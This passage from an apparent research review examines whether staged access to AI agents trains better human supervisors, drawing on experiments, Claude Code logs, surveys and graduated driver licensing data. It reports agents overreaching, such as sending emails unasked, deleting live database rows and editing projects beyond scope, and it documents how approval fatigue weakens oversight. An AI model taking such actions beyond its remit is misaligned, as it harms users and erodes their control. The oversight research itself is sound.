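People improved after a single round with feedback, which is encouraging for staged access. But everyone received the feedback, so ordinary practice could explain some of the gain. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap", and that suspicion may not last outside the laboratory. Participants also stayed overconfident. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 hidden defects they failed to fix, and the feedback barely changed their average confidence.

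It is less clear whether seeing the agent fail has a lasting effect. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Their vigilance seems to have disappeared after a single success, whereas the students in Manzey and colleagues' simulation kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses.

However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and chance probably explains part of the drop to 9%. Fading vigilance alone should have returned people to about 39%, the share of hidden defects fixed by participants who had not yet seen a visible failure. People may also learn more from finding out that they missed an error than from watching the agent fail a check, but the study did not compare the two.

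Skill at the underlying work mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Participants' prior use of agents made no detectable difference. A test on realistic errors would therefore be a better basis for promoting users than the number of sessions they have completed.

People's own reports of what they have learned are weaker evidence. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when an attacker had turned an agent against them. Most of those who noticed after a prominent warning said they would be more careful in future, but the study did not follow up to check whether they were.

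### The missing experiment

No published experiment with language-model agents appears to vary the order or pace at which people get access to an agent's powers, though several come close. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared an agent that needed approval for every message, one that sent everything itself and one that asked only in risky cases, but as separate conditions, not successive steps. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) gave each participant two kinds of software assistant with different levels of automation. It randomised their order to cancel out any effect of moving from one to the other, which is the effect that matters for staging.

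In *DoubleAgents* (2025), ten people used a scheduling agent on two consecutive days while it adapted to their preferences, with no second group on a different timetable. A pilot study by Zhou and colleagues reduced supervision over time. Its eight participants checked every step of their first task, which was meant to familiarise them with the agent, and only the end result of the next four. Because all eight followed the same sequence, the study can't show whether the first task helped.

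The smallest study that would fill this gap needs two groups and two sessions a week apart. It could reuse Yan's method with two scripted days of equal difficulty, alternating which day comes first.

- *The direct group* supervises a full-power assistant on both days. The assistant can send, pay and delete after an approval prompt.
- *The staged group* has a limited assistant on the first day. It drafts the same messages, fills the same shopping baskets and lists the same files for deletion, but can't carry anything out. On the second day, these participants get the full-power assistant, however well they did on the first.

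After the first day, both groups see which proposals or actions went beyond the request. The researchers then count how many overreach actions each person lets through at full power. If D₁ and D₂ are the direct group's averages on its first and second days, and S is the staged group's average on its only full-power day, transfer is

t = (D₁ − S) / (D₁ − D₂)

Suppose the direct group lets through 2.8 overreach actions on its first day, as Yan's approval group did, and 1.4 on its second. If the staged group lets through 2.1, then t = 0.5, meaning people learned half as much from a day with the limited assistant as from a day at full power. If S equals D₁, staging only delayed full access. If the direct group does not improve at all, there is no learning to transfer, and staging can be justified only by limiting exposure or improving the product.

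Judging by how much participants varied in Yan's experiment, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 actions between S and D₁. Paying participants $10 per session, as Yan did, would cost about $4,000. Estimating t precisely would take more people.

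## Usage records, interviews and surveys of people who use agents

Company logs cover real work and can follow a user from their first session with an agent to their seven-hundredth, which an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot do. Interviews and surveys add the users' reasons. But the people in these sources mostly chose their own level of access, so those who chose more may have differed from the start from those who chose less.

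### How access widens with use

The fullest record comes from Anthropic, which published figures in February 2026 on how Claude Code users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also stopped the agent while it was working more often as they gained experience. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (the work the agent does after one message from the user), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

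Many users therefore seem to give agents less autonomy at first and more later. But newcomers already let the agent run without approval prompts in a fifth of their sessions, and the most experienced users still kept the prompts in more than half of theirs. Part of the rise in sessions without prompts may also come from people turning off default prompts they had never wanted.

The two ends of the curve also represent different groups of people. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Somebody who opens Claude Code twice a week, or who gave up after the agent wrecked a project, appears only in the early part. Heavy users may be bolder and may have auto-approved a lot from their first week. A curve that followed the same people throughout would show whether they did.

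More autonomy has not yet meant riskier actions for most users. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers run on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, some form of human involvement accompanied 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve several hundred steps one at a time.

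### Better supervision or habituation

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, users have learned what to watch for, and their early practice with approval prompts may have helped them learn it.

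The rival explanation is *habituation*, in which people respond less and less to a signal that rarely matters. On this account, users tire of prompts, turn them off, and then notice some of the resulting problems after they have started. Interruptions would rise in this case too, because users without prompts have few other ways to stop the agent.

The higher interruption rate doesn't show that users stop the agent more often overall. Suppose that each turn brings up three approval prompts and a user refuses 7% of prompts at random. The user would then stop the agent by refusing at least one prompt in about 20% of turns. If the same user turns off the prompts and interrupts 9% of turns, the interruption rate has risen, but the user stops the agent in less than half as many turns.

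People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more steering. But interruptions don't always increase with experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

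To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and record what both the user and the agent did.

| What to record | If users supervise better | If users are habituated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped in time | A growing share | A shrinking share |
| Interruptions | Mostly in turns that were going wrong | About as common in other turns |
| Prompts turned off | Mostly for harmless actions | For harmless and dangerous actions alike |
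| Incidents per 1,000 actions without a prompt | Fewer with experience | As many or more |

The tasks would also have to be of similar difficulty. Anthropic's published figures cover how often people interrupt agents and auto-approve their actions, but not whether people caught the actions that mattered.

Logs from outside the company suggest that interruptions are a small part of supervision. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure once it had finished. This is often soon enough for code, because a developer can discard a bad change, but it would be too late for an email the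 agent had already sent.

Users who often push back on an agent can still miss security weaknesses in its code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code that developers kept. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the developer wrote it all. Users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a weakness becomes an incident only if somebody exploits it.

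#### The same reviewers over time

The best record that follows the same people over several months is of code review, in which a person checks a proposed change before a project adopts it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made between January and July 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by AI agents. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

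Reviewers also left an average of 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of reviews than in the first, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned that the agents were good would have kept inspecting their work as closely.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, however closely they read. Approvals and comments would therefore move in opposite directions in either case. All four main agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. But each reviewer's experience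 increases over time, and a median of 17 reviews per person is little data for separating the effect of experience from that of the date.

Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, although better agents would produce the same contrast. The study shows that people did less visible checking as they gained experience, but not whether they missed more problems.

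### What a 93% approval rate can show

Getting used to permission requests is usually called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

A high approval rate alone is not evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action approved 94% of necessary actions and 40% of overreach. At those rates, they would approve 93.5% of all requests if 1 in 100 were overreach. Someone who refused 7% of requests at random would have almost the same approval rate but stop only 7% of the overreach, compared with 60% for Yan's participants.

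To test how alert people were, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one of the approval prompts in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is more direct evidence of fatigue than any approval rate, although the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

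The study also raises a problem for products that use approval as a training stage. If alertness doesn't recover between sessions, a newcomer could learn from a hundred routine prompts to approve actions without checking them, and a longer first stage would produce worse supervisors. The study covered only single sessions, so alertness may well recover by the next morning.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users probably reject many of these plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. But a plan is also written in ordinary language and shown before work starts, while a permission request may show one long command in the middle of a job. A first stage with a few important decisions might keep users more alert than one with hundreds of small ones.

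Many users find ways to avoid approving each small action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all checks turned off. A user who writes a broad rule to get rid of one irritating prompt moves up several stages of access, perhaps without realising it.

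*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The agent was running with automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the approval prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The 80 are 28% of the total, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with checks off. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of users, but the 80 reports alone don't show that turning off approval prompts raises the risk.

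Anthropic has one record of how serious the harm was, covering sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the damage and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

If that difference holds generally, manual approval is a poor choice for the safe first stage. But the comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, the systems may flag different kinds of session in each mode, and the percentages do not apply to the far larger number of unflagged sessions. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode when it published the percentages. The results are not broken down by users' experience, so they cannot show whether beginners caused more of the harm.

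### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) points to users' knowledge of the task as a relevant kind of experience. Rules based on time or sessions instead rely on the assumption that people who have used an agent more will use it better. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and rated how well the user knew the task, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

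Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work that matched the request. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, while other users did so 5% to 7% of the time. These comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and with users in similar occupations.

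The ratings measure knowledge of the task, not practice with the agent. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed but can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow counts as an expert. The data also contain fewer than two sessions per person on average, so they can show little about how people learn to use the agent.

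A rule that counts sessions could therefore give wider access to the wrong people. Someone might complete 200 sessions on spreadsheets and then get permission to have an agent reconfigure a server, despite knowing nothing about servers. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is consistent with this concern, since knowing the programming language mattered more than having used agents. A product could ask people to show that they understand a particular kind of work before the agent may do it unsupervised.

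The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because a model rated both from the same transcript, and a competent user can seem less expert when a session goes badly. Success also doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent can pass every test and still publish a password. Conversely, a novice who gives up on a troubled session may have chosen the safest way to end it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, so experts could have more incidents per session while having fewer per action.

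Practice may help a little. *Learning curves*, a report by Anthropic (2026), compared people who had signed up for its chat assistant at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 4 points after adjustment for the task, model, country and type of use. These users may have learned to write better requests, but people who got poor results in the first months had probably left by then, which would also raise the group's success rate.

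Those long-standing users were also less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction, and more likely to work through it with the model. Claude Code users instead moved towards auto-approve. Growing experience evidently does not lead everyone to delegate more, and the prompts may account for some of the shift in Claude Code.

### What newcomers regret

Researchers can't tell from logs whether users were happy with what an agent did. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw in a session of about 45 minutes. All the students had used ChatGPT but never OpenClaw. They worked with invented documents, and the emails went to a test account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

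| Task, in order | Trust in the agent | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. Most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked permission first. Eight students were also surprised, though less so, when the agent saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

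One student had explicitly told OpenClaw to send the email and still thought it should have paused for a review. The agent did what the student asked, so it did not overreach, but the case shows that newcomers may not foresee which step they will want to check. If the product had begun with drafts only, the student could have discovered this without a professor receiving anything.

The limits the students wanted depended on the kind of action. Their trust returned to 3.95 in the next task, where the agent only gave advice, and their wish to be asked first fell by more than two points. This supports separate permissions for sending, deleting and reading.

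Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice and novelty may have affected the ratings. Participants also reacted strongly to the email partly because the version of OpenClaw they used offered no preview. Afterwards, nine of the 20 said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. So quite a few newcomers would choose a limited start without official advice, at least right after an unpleasant surprise.

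### What practitioners say about scope, risk and fatigue

People who work with agents every week describe similar limits and say their attention wears off. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only about 5% of survey respondents had used such tools for less than six months.

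Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant an agent access if it was read-only, 82% if the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 81% if the access had clear bounds. Many would never grant administrator rights (56%) or access to sensitive data (62%) or to email and other personal information (59%), and 23% would never allow deletion. The last stage for these users is well short of full access, so it would be a mistake to design a product on the assumption that everyone will eventually grant it.

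People read riskier requests more closely. About three quarters said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% over requests they had not expected. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, but still preferred to do any justified deletion by hand.

Fatigue undermined these habits. Just under half of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said nobody would read anything under a three-hour deadline. Self-reports probably understate the problem, since 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

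About 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, which is a better reason for paying less attention. It is reasonable if they would have noticed the agent's failures, but 63% of respondents sometimes doubted whether agents had done what they reported. A person who doubts an agent's reports and no longer checks its work has little evidence left that it is reliable.

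*Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may have approved actions when they were tired or facing a deadline. The same warning applies to any rule that allows wider automation based on a record of approvals.

Some users learned about scope from bad experiences. One interviewee asked for a change to a single project but gave the agent access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. If reading about other people's accidents can make users more cautious, a good account of a few incidents might teach newcomers some of what a low-risk stage is supposed to teach, though the effect of a written warning may fade as quickly as it did in the laboratory.

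The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to answer. The survey is better evidence of which reasons people have than of how common each reason is.

### When the agent asks for too much

An agent's mistakes can make people less willing to let it share their data, at least while they can see the mistake. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read descriptions of situations and decided whether the assistant could share particular data always, this time only, not this time or never. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it did not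 need.

In the questions without a mistake, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% in the questions with one. The proportion who chose "never share", the firmest refusal, at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%.

The first of these changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because only five questions contained a mistake. People had fewer chances to choose "always share", which would raise the figure even if their attitudes stayed the same. Having fewer questions cannot explain the second change, because it would have made "never share" rarer, and more people chose it.

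Before deciding on permissions, participants marked which data they thought the assistant needed. They refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they had recognised it as unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, even though every question warned that the assistant might collect too much. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary.

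Wu and colleagues compared answers to two types of question, and participants risked no data of their own. The study supports only the claim that people tighten permissions when they recognise an excessive request. Staging would require a narrower effect, that one mistake makes people more careful with later requests, which the study did not test. It also found that people who knew AI well and used it often tended to share more, so familiarity may make people more permissive and offset any caution they learn from mistakes.

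### Whether people stage access by themselves

Many people stage an agent's access without being told to, but mostly according to the type of action. They let it read and advise from the first day, hesitate to let it send or delete, and keep some things off limits permanently. Their reasons are usually sound, since they consider how far any damage could spread and whether they could undo it. They go wrong in judging particular requests, as Wu and colleagues' participants did when they shared data the assistant didn't need.

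Some people widen an agent's access over time because it has proved reliable, and others because they are tired, busy or used to the prompts. In the practitioners' survey, about a third cited the agent's reliability and about a third cited being used to the prompts, though one person can have both reasons. A single switch that turns off every prompt makes fatigue riskier, because someone tired of approving test runs also loses the check on deleting a database.

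Voluntary staging is also least helpful to the users who may need it most, because newcomers who turn on auto-approve in their first week skip the cautious stage. The logs contain no sign that these newcomers are especially skilled. Anthropic's records of expertise suggest that it is safer to give wide access to people who know the work, whether or not they have used agents much.

Existing logs might provide a fair comparison. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code users on individual and team plans started in auto mode, while new users on Enterprise plans generally started with prompts until their default changed later in the autumn. Enterprise users who joined in September therefore worked with prompts for some weeks, then switched to auto mode on a date unrelated to their skill. Anthropic could compare the number of incidents in their first 100 auto-mode sessions with the number in the first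 100 sessions of users on individual plans who started in auto mode when the Enterprise default changed.

Both groups would then use the same version of the product. They would still differ in other ways because companies supervise their staff more closely, but Anthropic could estimate part of that difference from people who joined before August, when both groups started with prompts. The result would show whether practice with approval prompts reduces later incidents. It would be weaker evidence on starting with low-risk tasks, because new Enterprise users could give the agent dangerous work from the first day as long as they approved each step.

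## Graduated driver licensing as a large-scale test

Anthropic could use its logs to compare people whose access widened on different dates, and driver licensing already provides a similar comparison. From 1996, US states began to let teenagers drive in stages, each state on its own timetable, and police recorded the crashes before and after. Researchers have asked whether these laws prevent crashes or postpone them. Most of the evidence suggests that they postpone them, with a notable exception in Australia.

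### Three phases, adopted state by state

*Graduated driver licensing* gives teenagers access to the road in stages. In the learner phase, a teenager may drive only with a fully licensed driver in the car. In the intermediate phase, the teenager may drive unsupervised, but with a ban on late-night driving, a limit on young passengers, or both. A full licence removes these restrictions.

New Zealand introduced the first full graduated licensing scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*. Florida became the first US state to adopt one in 1996, and every state had some version by January 2012 (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2016, *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents*). The reasoning, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2017), is that people get much better at complex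 tasks with experience, but this takes time, so beginners should get a lot of practice where inexperience is least dangerous. The case for staged access to AI agents is almost the same.

Drivers move to the next stage mainly based on age and time. In most states the rules lapse at 18, so someone who waits until then to get a license can skip most of the scheme.

States adopted the laws on different dates, so researchers can compare each state with its own past and with states that had not yet acted. This lets them separate the effect of the laws from that of safer cars or more expensive petrol. Teenagers also didn't choose their state's law, so the cautious ones did not opt into the staged group, as cautious Claude Code users may have done. But states did not adopt the laws at random, and a state that tightened its licensing rules may have improved road safety in other ways at the same time.

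### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, studied quarterly data from every state from 1986 to 2007. They called a programme strong if it restricted both night driving and passengers, and weak if it restricted only one. The table shows how the fatal crash rate per head of population differed from the rate without any of the main rules, with 95% confidence intervals. The figures for weak programmes come from the version of the paper in Masten's doctoral thesis, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program Core Components* (2011).

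| Age of driver | Strong programmes | Weak programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −26% (−35 to −16) | −16% (−25 to −6) |
| 17 | −9% (−17 to +1) | −2% (−8 to +4) |
| 18 | +12% (+1 to +23) | +10% (+3 to +18) |
| 19 | +5% (−2 to +13) | 0% (−8 to +8) |
| 16 to 19 combined | −3% (−8 to +3) | −1% (−5 to +3) |

The rise at 18 nearly cancels the larger percentage fall at 16 because fatal crashes are much more common at 18. Over the whole period, the yearly rate of fatal crashes was 28 per 100,000 people at 16 and 46 at 18. Under strong programmes, this means roughly seven fewer fatal crashes per 100,000 people each year at 16 and five or six more at 18.

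The medical news site MDedge reports the published totals for strong and weak programmes combined as 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at age 16 and 1,086 more at 18. The thesis version also includes ages 17 and 19, which brings the totals to 1,780 fewer crashes at 16 and 17 and 1,343 more at 18 and 19. It concludes that 75% of the reduction among younger teenagers was "merely delayed rather than prevented". The net reduction of 437 crashes is uncertain because the combined results are also compatible with no change. In HCPLive's *Limitations for teen drivers effective at 16 but not at 18*, Masten describes the result as a "washout" that saved some lives but far fewer than the researchers had hoped.

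Delaying when teenagers start driving by itself lowers the number of crashes they have by age 19, so even a definite reduction would not prove that the restrictions had taught anyone to drive better.

Drivers aged 16 to 19 had a 3% lower rate of fatal crashes under strong programmes than without any of the main rules, after Masten and colleagues adjusted for each state's existing trend, unemployment, other traffic laws and the crash rates of adults. Before these adjustments, the difference was 36%, with 30 fatal crashes per 100,000 people under strong programmes and 47 without the rules.

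Not every study finds a rise at 18. *Graduated driver licensing laws and insurance collision claim frequencies of teenage drivers* estimates that laws rated good, compared with laws rated poor, reduced claims by 20% at age 16 and by less among older teenagers. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reviews a study of a 2007 law, after which crashes fell by 37% at ages 16 and 17, 25% at 18 to 20 and 15% at 25 to 29. Both studies include many minor crashes, so the rise at 18 may be limited to the most serious ones. The rise may also be small, because the interval around the estimate for strong programmes starts at 1%.

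### Less driving or safer driving

Crashes per teenager can fall because teenagers drive less or because they drive better. In *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) separated these effects without knowing how far anyone had driven. They used police reports from 12 states between 1990 and 2005 to compare the numbers of crashes involving two teenage drivers, a teenager and an adult, and two adults.

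Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's 2008 draft sets out the method. Let N be the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver, and θ the risk that a teenager causes a crash, relative to an adult. If drivers meet at random, the three kinds of crash should occur in the proportions

θN² : (1 + θ)N : 1

The first row of the table uses invented figures, with one teenage driver for every ten adult drivers and teenagers twice as likely as adults to cause a crash. The other rows show what would happen if a law halved either the amount teenagers drive or their risk of causing a crash.

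| Situation | Two teenagers | Teenager and adult | Two adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 20 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Half as much teenage driving | 5 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Half the risk per teenager | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |

Halving the amount teenagers drive removes three quarters of the crashes between teenagers, because such a crash needs two of them on the road, while halving their risk removes only half. The method assumes that drivers meet at random, which is doubtful if many teenagers drive home from the same party. It must also assume that teenagers are riskier than adults, because the same crash counts can fit a second pair of values for driving and risk, in which teenagers are safer.

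Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway concluded that the laws reduced crashes at ages 15 to 17 by limiting how much teenagers drove, mainly at night, but did not make their driving safer. They also found that teenagers who had been through the scheme did not drive better in later years. The 2008 draft had tentatively reported a lasting improvement, so the finding about later years seems to depend on details of the analysis.

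*Graduated driver licensing in Wisconsin* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who was at fault. The crash rate fell by 13.8% for 16-year-olds and 6.2% for 17-year-olds, but the odds that a teenage driver in a crash was to blame did not change significantly. If the teenagers had become more skilful, they should have caused a smaller share of their crashes.

Travel diaries measure exposure more directly. Zhu and colleagues used national surveys from 1995 to 2009 in which people, including about 12,400 aged 16 or 17, recorded every trip on one randomly chosen day. The 16- and 17-year-olds living under a graduated licensing law drove about 20% fewer kilometres than otherwise expected. At 16 the reduction was 21%, with an interval from 2% to 37%. That 21% lies between the falls in fatal crashes that Masten and colleagues found for weak and strong programmes. Less driving could therefore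 account for the entire improvement at 16, although the interval is too wide to rule out some gain in skill.

The teenagers did not clearly replace the lost driving with walking, cycling or taking the bus, and some broke the rules. In a California survey that Zhu and colleagues cite, 44% of teenagers said they had driven at night despite the restriction, and 31% said they had carried prohibited passengers. The laws therefore reduced exposure less than lawmakers intended.

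### Why fatal crashes rose at 18

One explanation for the rise is that 18-year-olds had driven less when they were younger, and so had less experience. Another is that some teenagers waited until 18 to avoid the rules, which would put more complete beginners on the road at that age. For someone designing an agent product, lack of experience would mean that the restricted stages prepare people poorly, while waiting would mean that the stages might work if people could not get around them.

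Masten thinks the more likely cause is that teenagers waited longer to get a licence. After California introduced its scheme, fewer people got one at 16 and 17, and more at 18 and 19. Comparable national data don't exist because states counted licensed teenagers too inconsistently.

A 2012 survey suggests that few people wait for this reason. Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2014) questioned 1,039 people across the US for *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, and 54% had got a licence before turning 18. The others rated possible reasons for the delay. The table shows how many considered each one somewhat or very important.

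| Reason for not getting a licence sooner | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not have a car | 44% |
| Could get around without driving | 39% |
| Driving was too expensive | 36% |
| Did not get around to it | 35% |
| Special requirements made it hard to get a licence younger | 23% |
| Did not want a licence with special restrictions | 21% |

Just 32% of the late starters had a licence before they turned 19, and those who considered the rules important were hardly any quicker than the rest. People who were only waiting for the rules to lapse would be expected to get a licence soon after their 18th birthday.

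About 46% of the sample had no licence at 18, 23% of those blamed the special requirements, and about a third of late starters got a licence within a year. By a rough estimate, then, around 3% of all 18-year-olds put off driving because of the requirements and got a licence within a year. To raise the whole age group's fatal crash rate by 12%, each of them would have to add three to four times the group's average rate, which seems too much for inexperience to explain. A rise near the bottom of the interval would require far less.

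The survey is inconclusive because nearly every state had a scheme by 2012, leaving no earlier group for comparison. Teenagers may also have been influenced by the rules without recognising it. For example, someone who "did not get around to it" may have been put off by having to hold a learner's permit for six months.

The alternative explanation is lack of experience, in which case more supervised practice might help. Masten compared states by how many hours of it they required. Across ages 16 to 19, requiring 50 to 60 hours was associated with 11% more fatal crashes than requiring none (interval 3% to 21%). Requiring people to hold a learner's permit for 9 to 12 months was associated with 12% fewer (interval 1% to 21%). Masten tested 26 versions of the rules, so chance alone would probably produce one or two results like these. Still, the results suggest that making teenagers wait did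 more than requiring practice hours, as one would expect if the laws work mainly by limiting exposure.

### Ohio's late starters and Queensland's older beginners

Ohio has a more demanding scheme than most states. Applicants under 18 need 24 hours of lessons, eight hours of driving with an instructor, 50 hours of other practice and at least six months with a permit. These requirements don't apply to applicants aged 18 or over. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) tracked the crashes of people under 25 who got their first licence in Ohio in 2018.

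| Age at first licence | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19 to 20 | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21 to 24 | 27.2 | 130.5 |

People who started at 18, as soon as the requirements lapsed, crashed most. After adjustment for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit and test results, those who started at 16 still had 27% fewer crashes in the first two months and 19% fewer over the year. This looks like good evidence that drivers who went through the stages had learned something.

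However, the oldest group had skipped the same requirements and crashed about as rarely as the 16-year-olds, so skipping the stages can't fully explain the high rate at 18. People who get a licence at exactly 18 may differ from other beginners, or they may be at an especially risky age. Many of the 16-year-olds were also still under restrictions during the year studied, and Walshe and colleagues had no record of how far anyone drove. The younger drivers may have crashed less because they drove better, or just because they spent less time on the road late at night.

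In the Ohio records, each extra failed attempt at the driving test was associated with 8% more crashes in the following year, even among people who eventually passed. The email ladder described earlier allows retakes after more practice. On this evidence, it should perhaps also keep approval prompts on longer for users who needed several attempts.

Waiting to avoid the rules is harder in the Australian state of Queensland, where most of them apply to anyone who starts before 25. A reform in July 2007 doubled the minimum learner period to a year and required 100 hours of supervised driving, though an hour with an instructor could count as three for the first ten lessons. It also limited young passengers late at night in the first year of driving alone, and banned phone use and powerful cars. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and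 colleagues, 2018) compared crash trends before and after the reform.

After the reform, crashes per licence holder fell by 13.1% a year among all beginners. But this figure includes learners, and the longer learner period increased the share of beginners who were supervised, low-risk drivers. Crashes fell by 9.3% a year among people driving alone on a provisional licence, and by 6.7% a year among fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29, whom the new rules did not cover. The reform can therefore account for at most a modest part of the decline. The difference between these two groups was smaller for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, which fell by 3.6% a year against 2.4%. The share of all such crashes that involved a beginner followed the same trend as before the reform.

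Queensland changed so many rules at once that it is impossible to isolate the effect of the 100 hours. Evidence from neighbouring New South Wales suggests that the extra hours add little. The state began requiring 50 hours in 2000, and one study found that teenage crashes fell as a result. It raised the requirement to 120 hours in 2007, and two studies found no further change.

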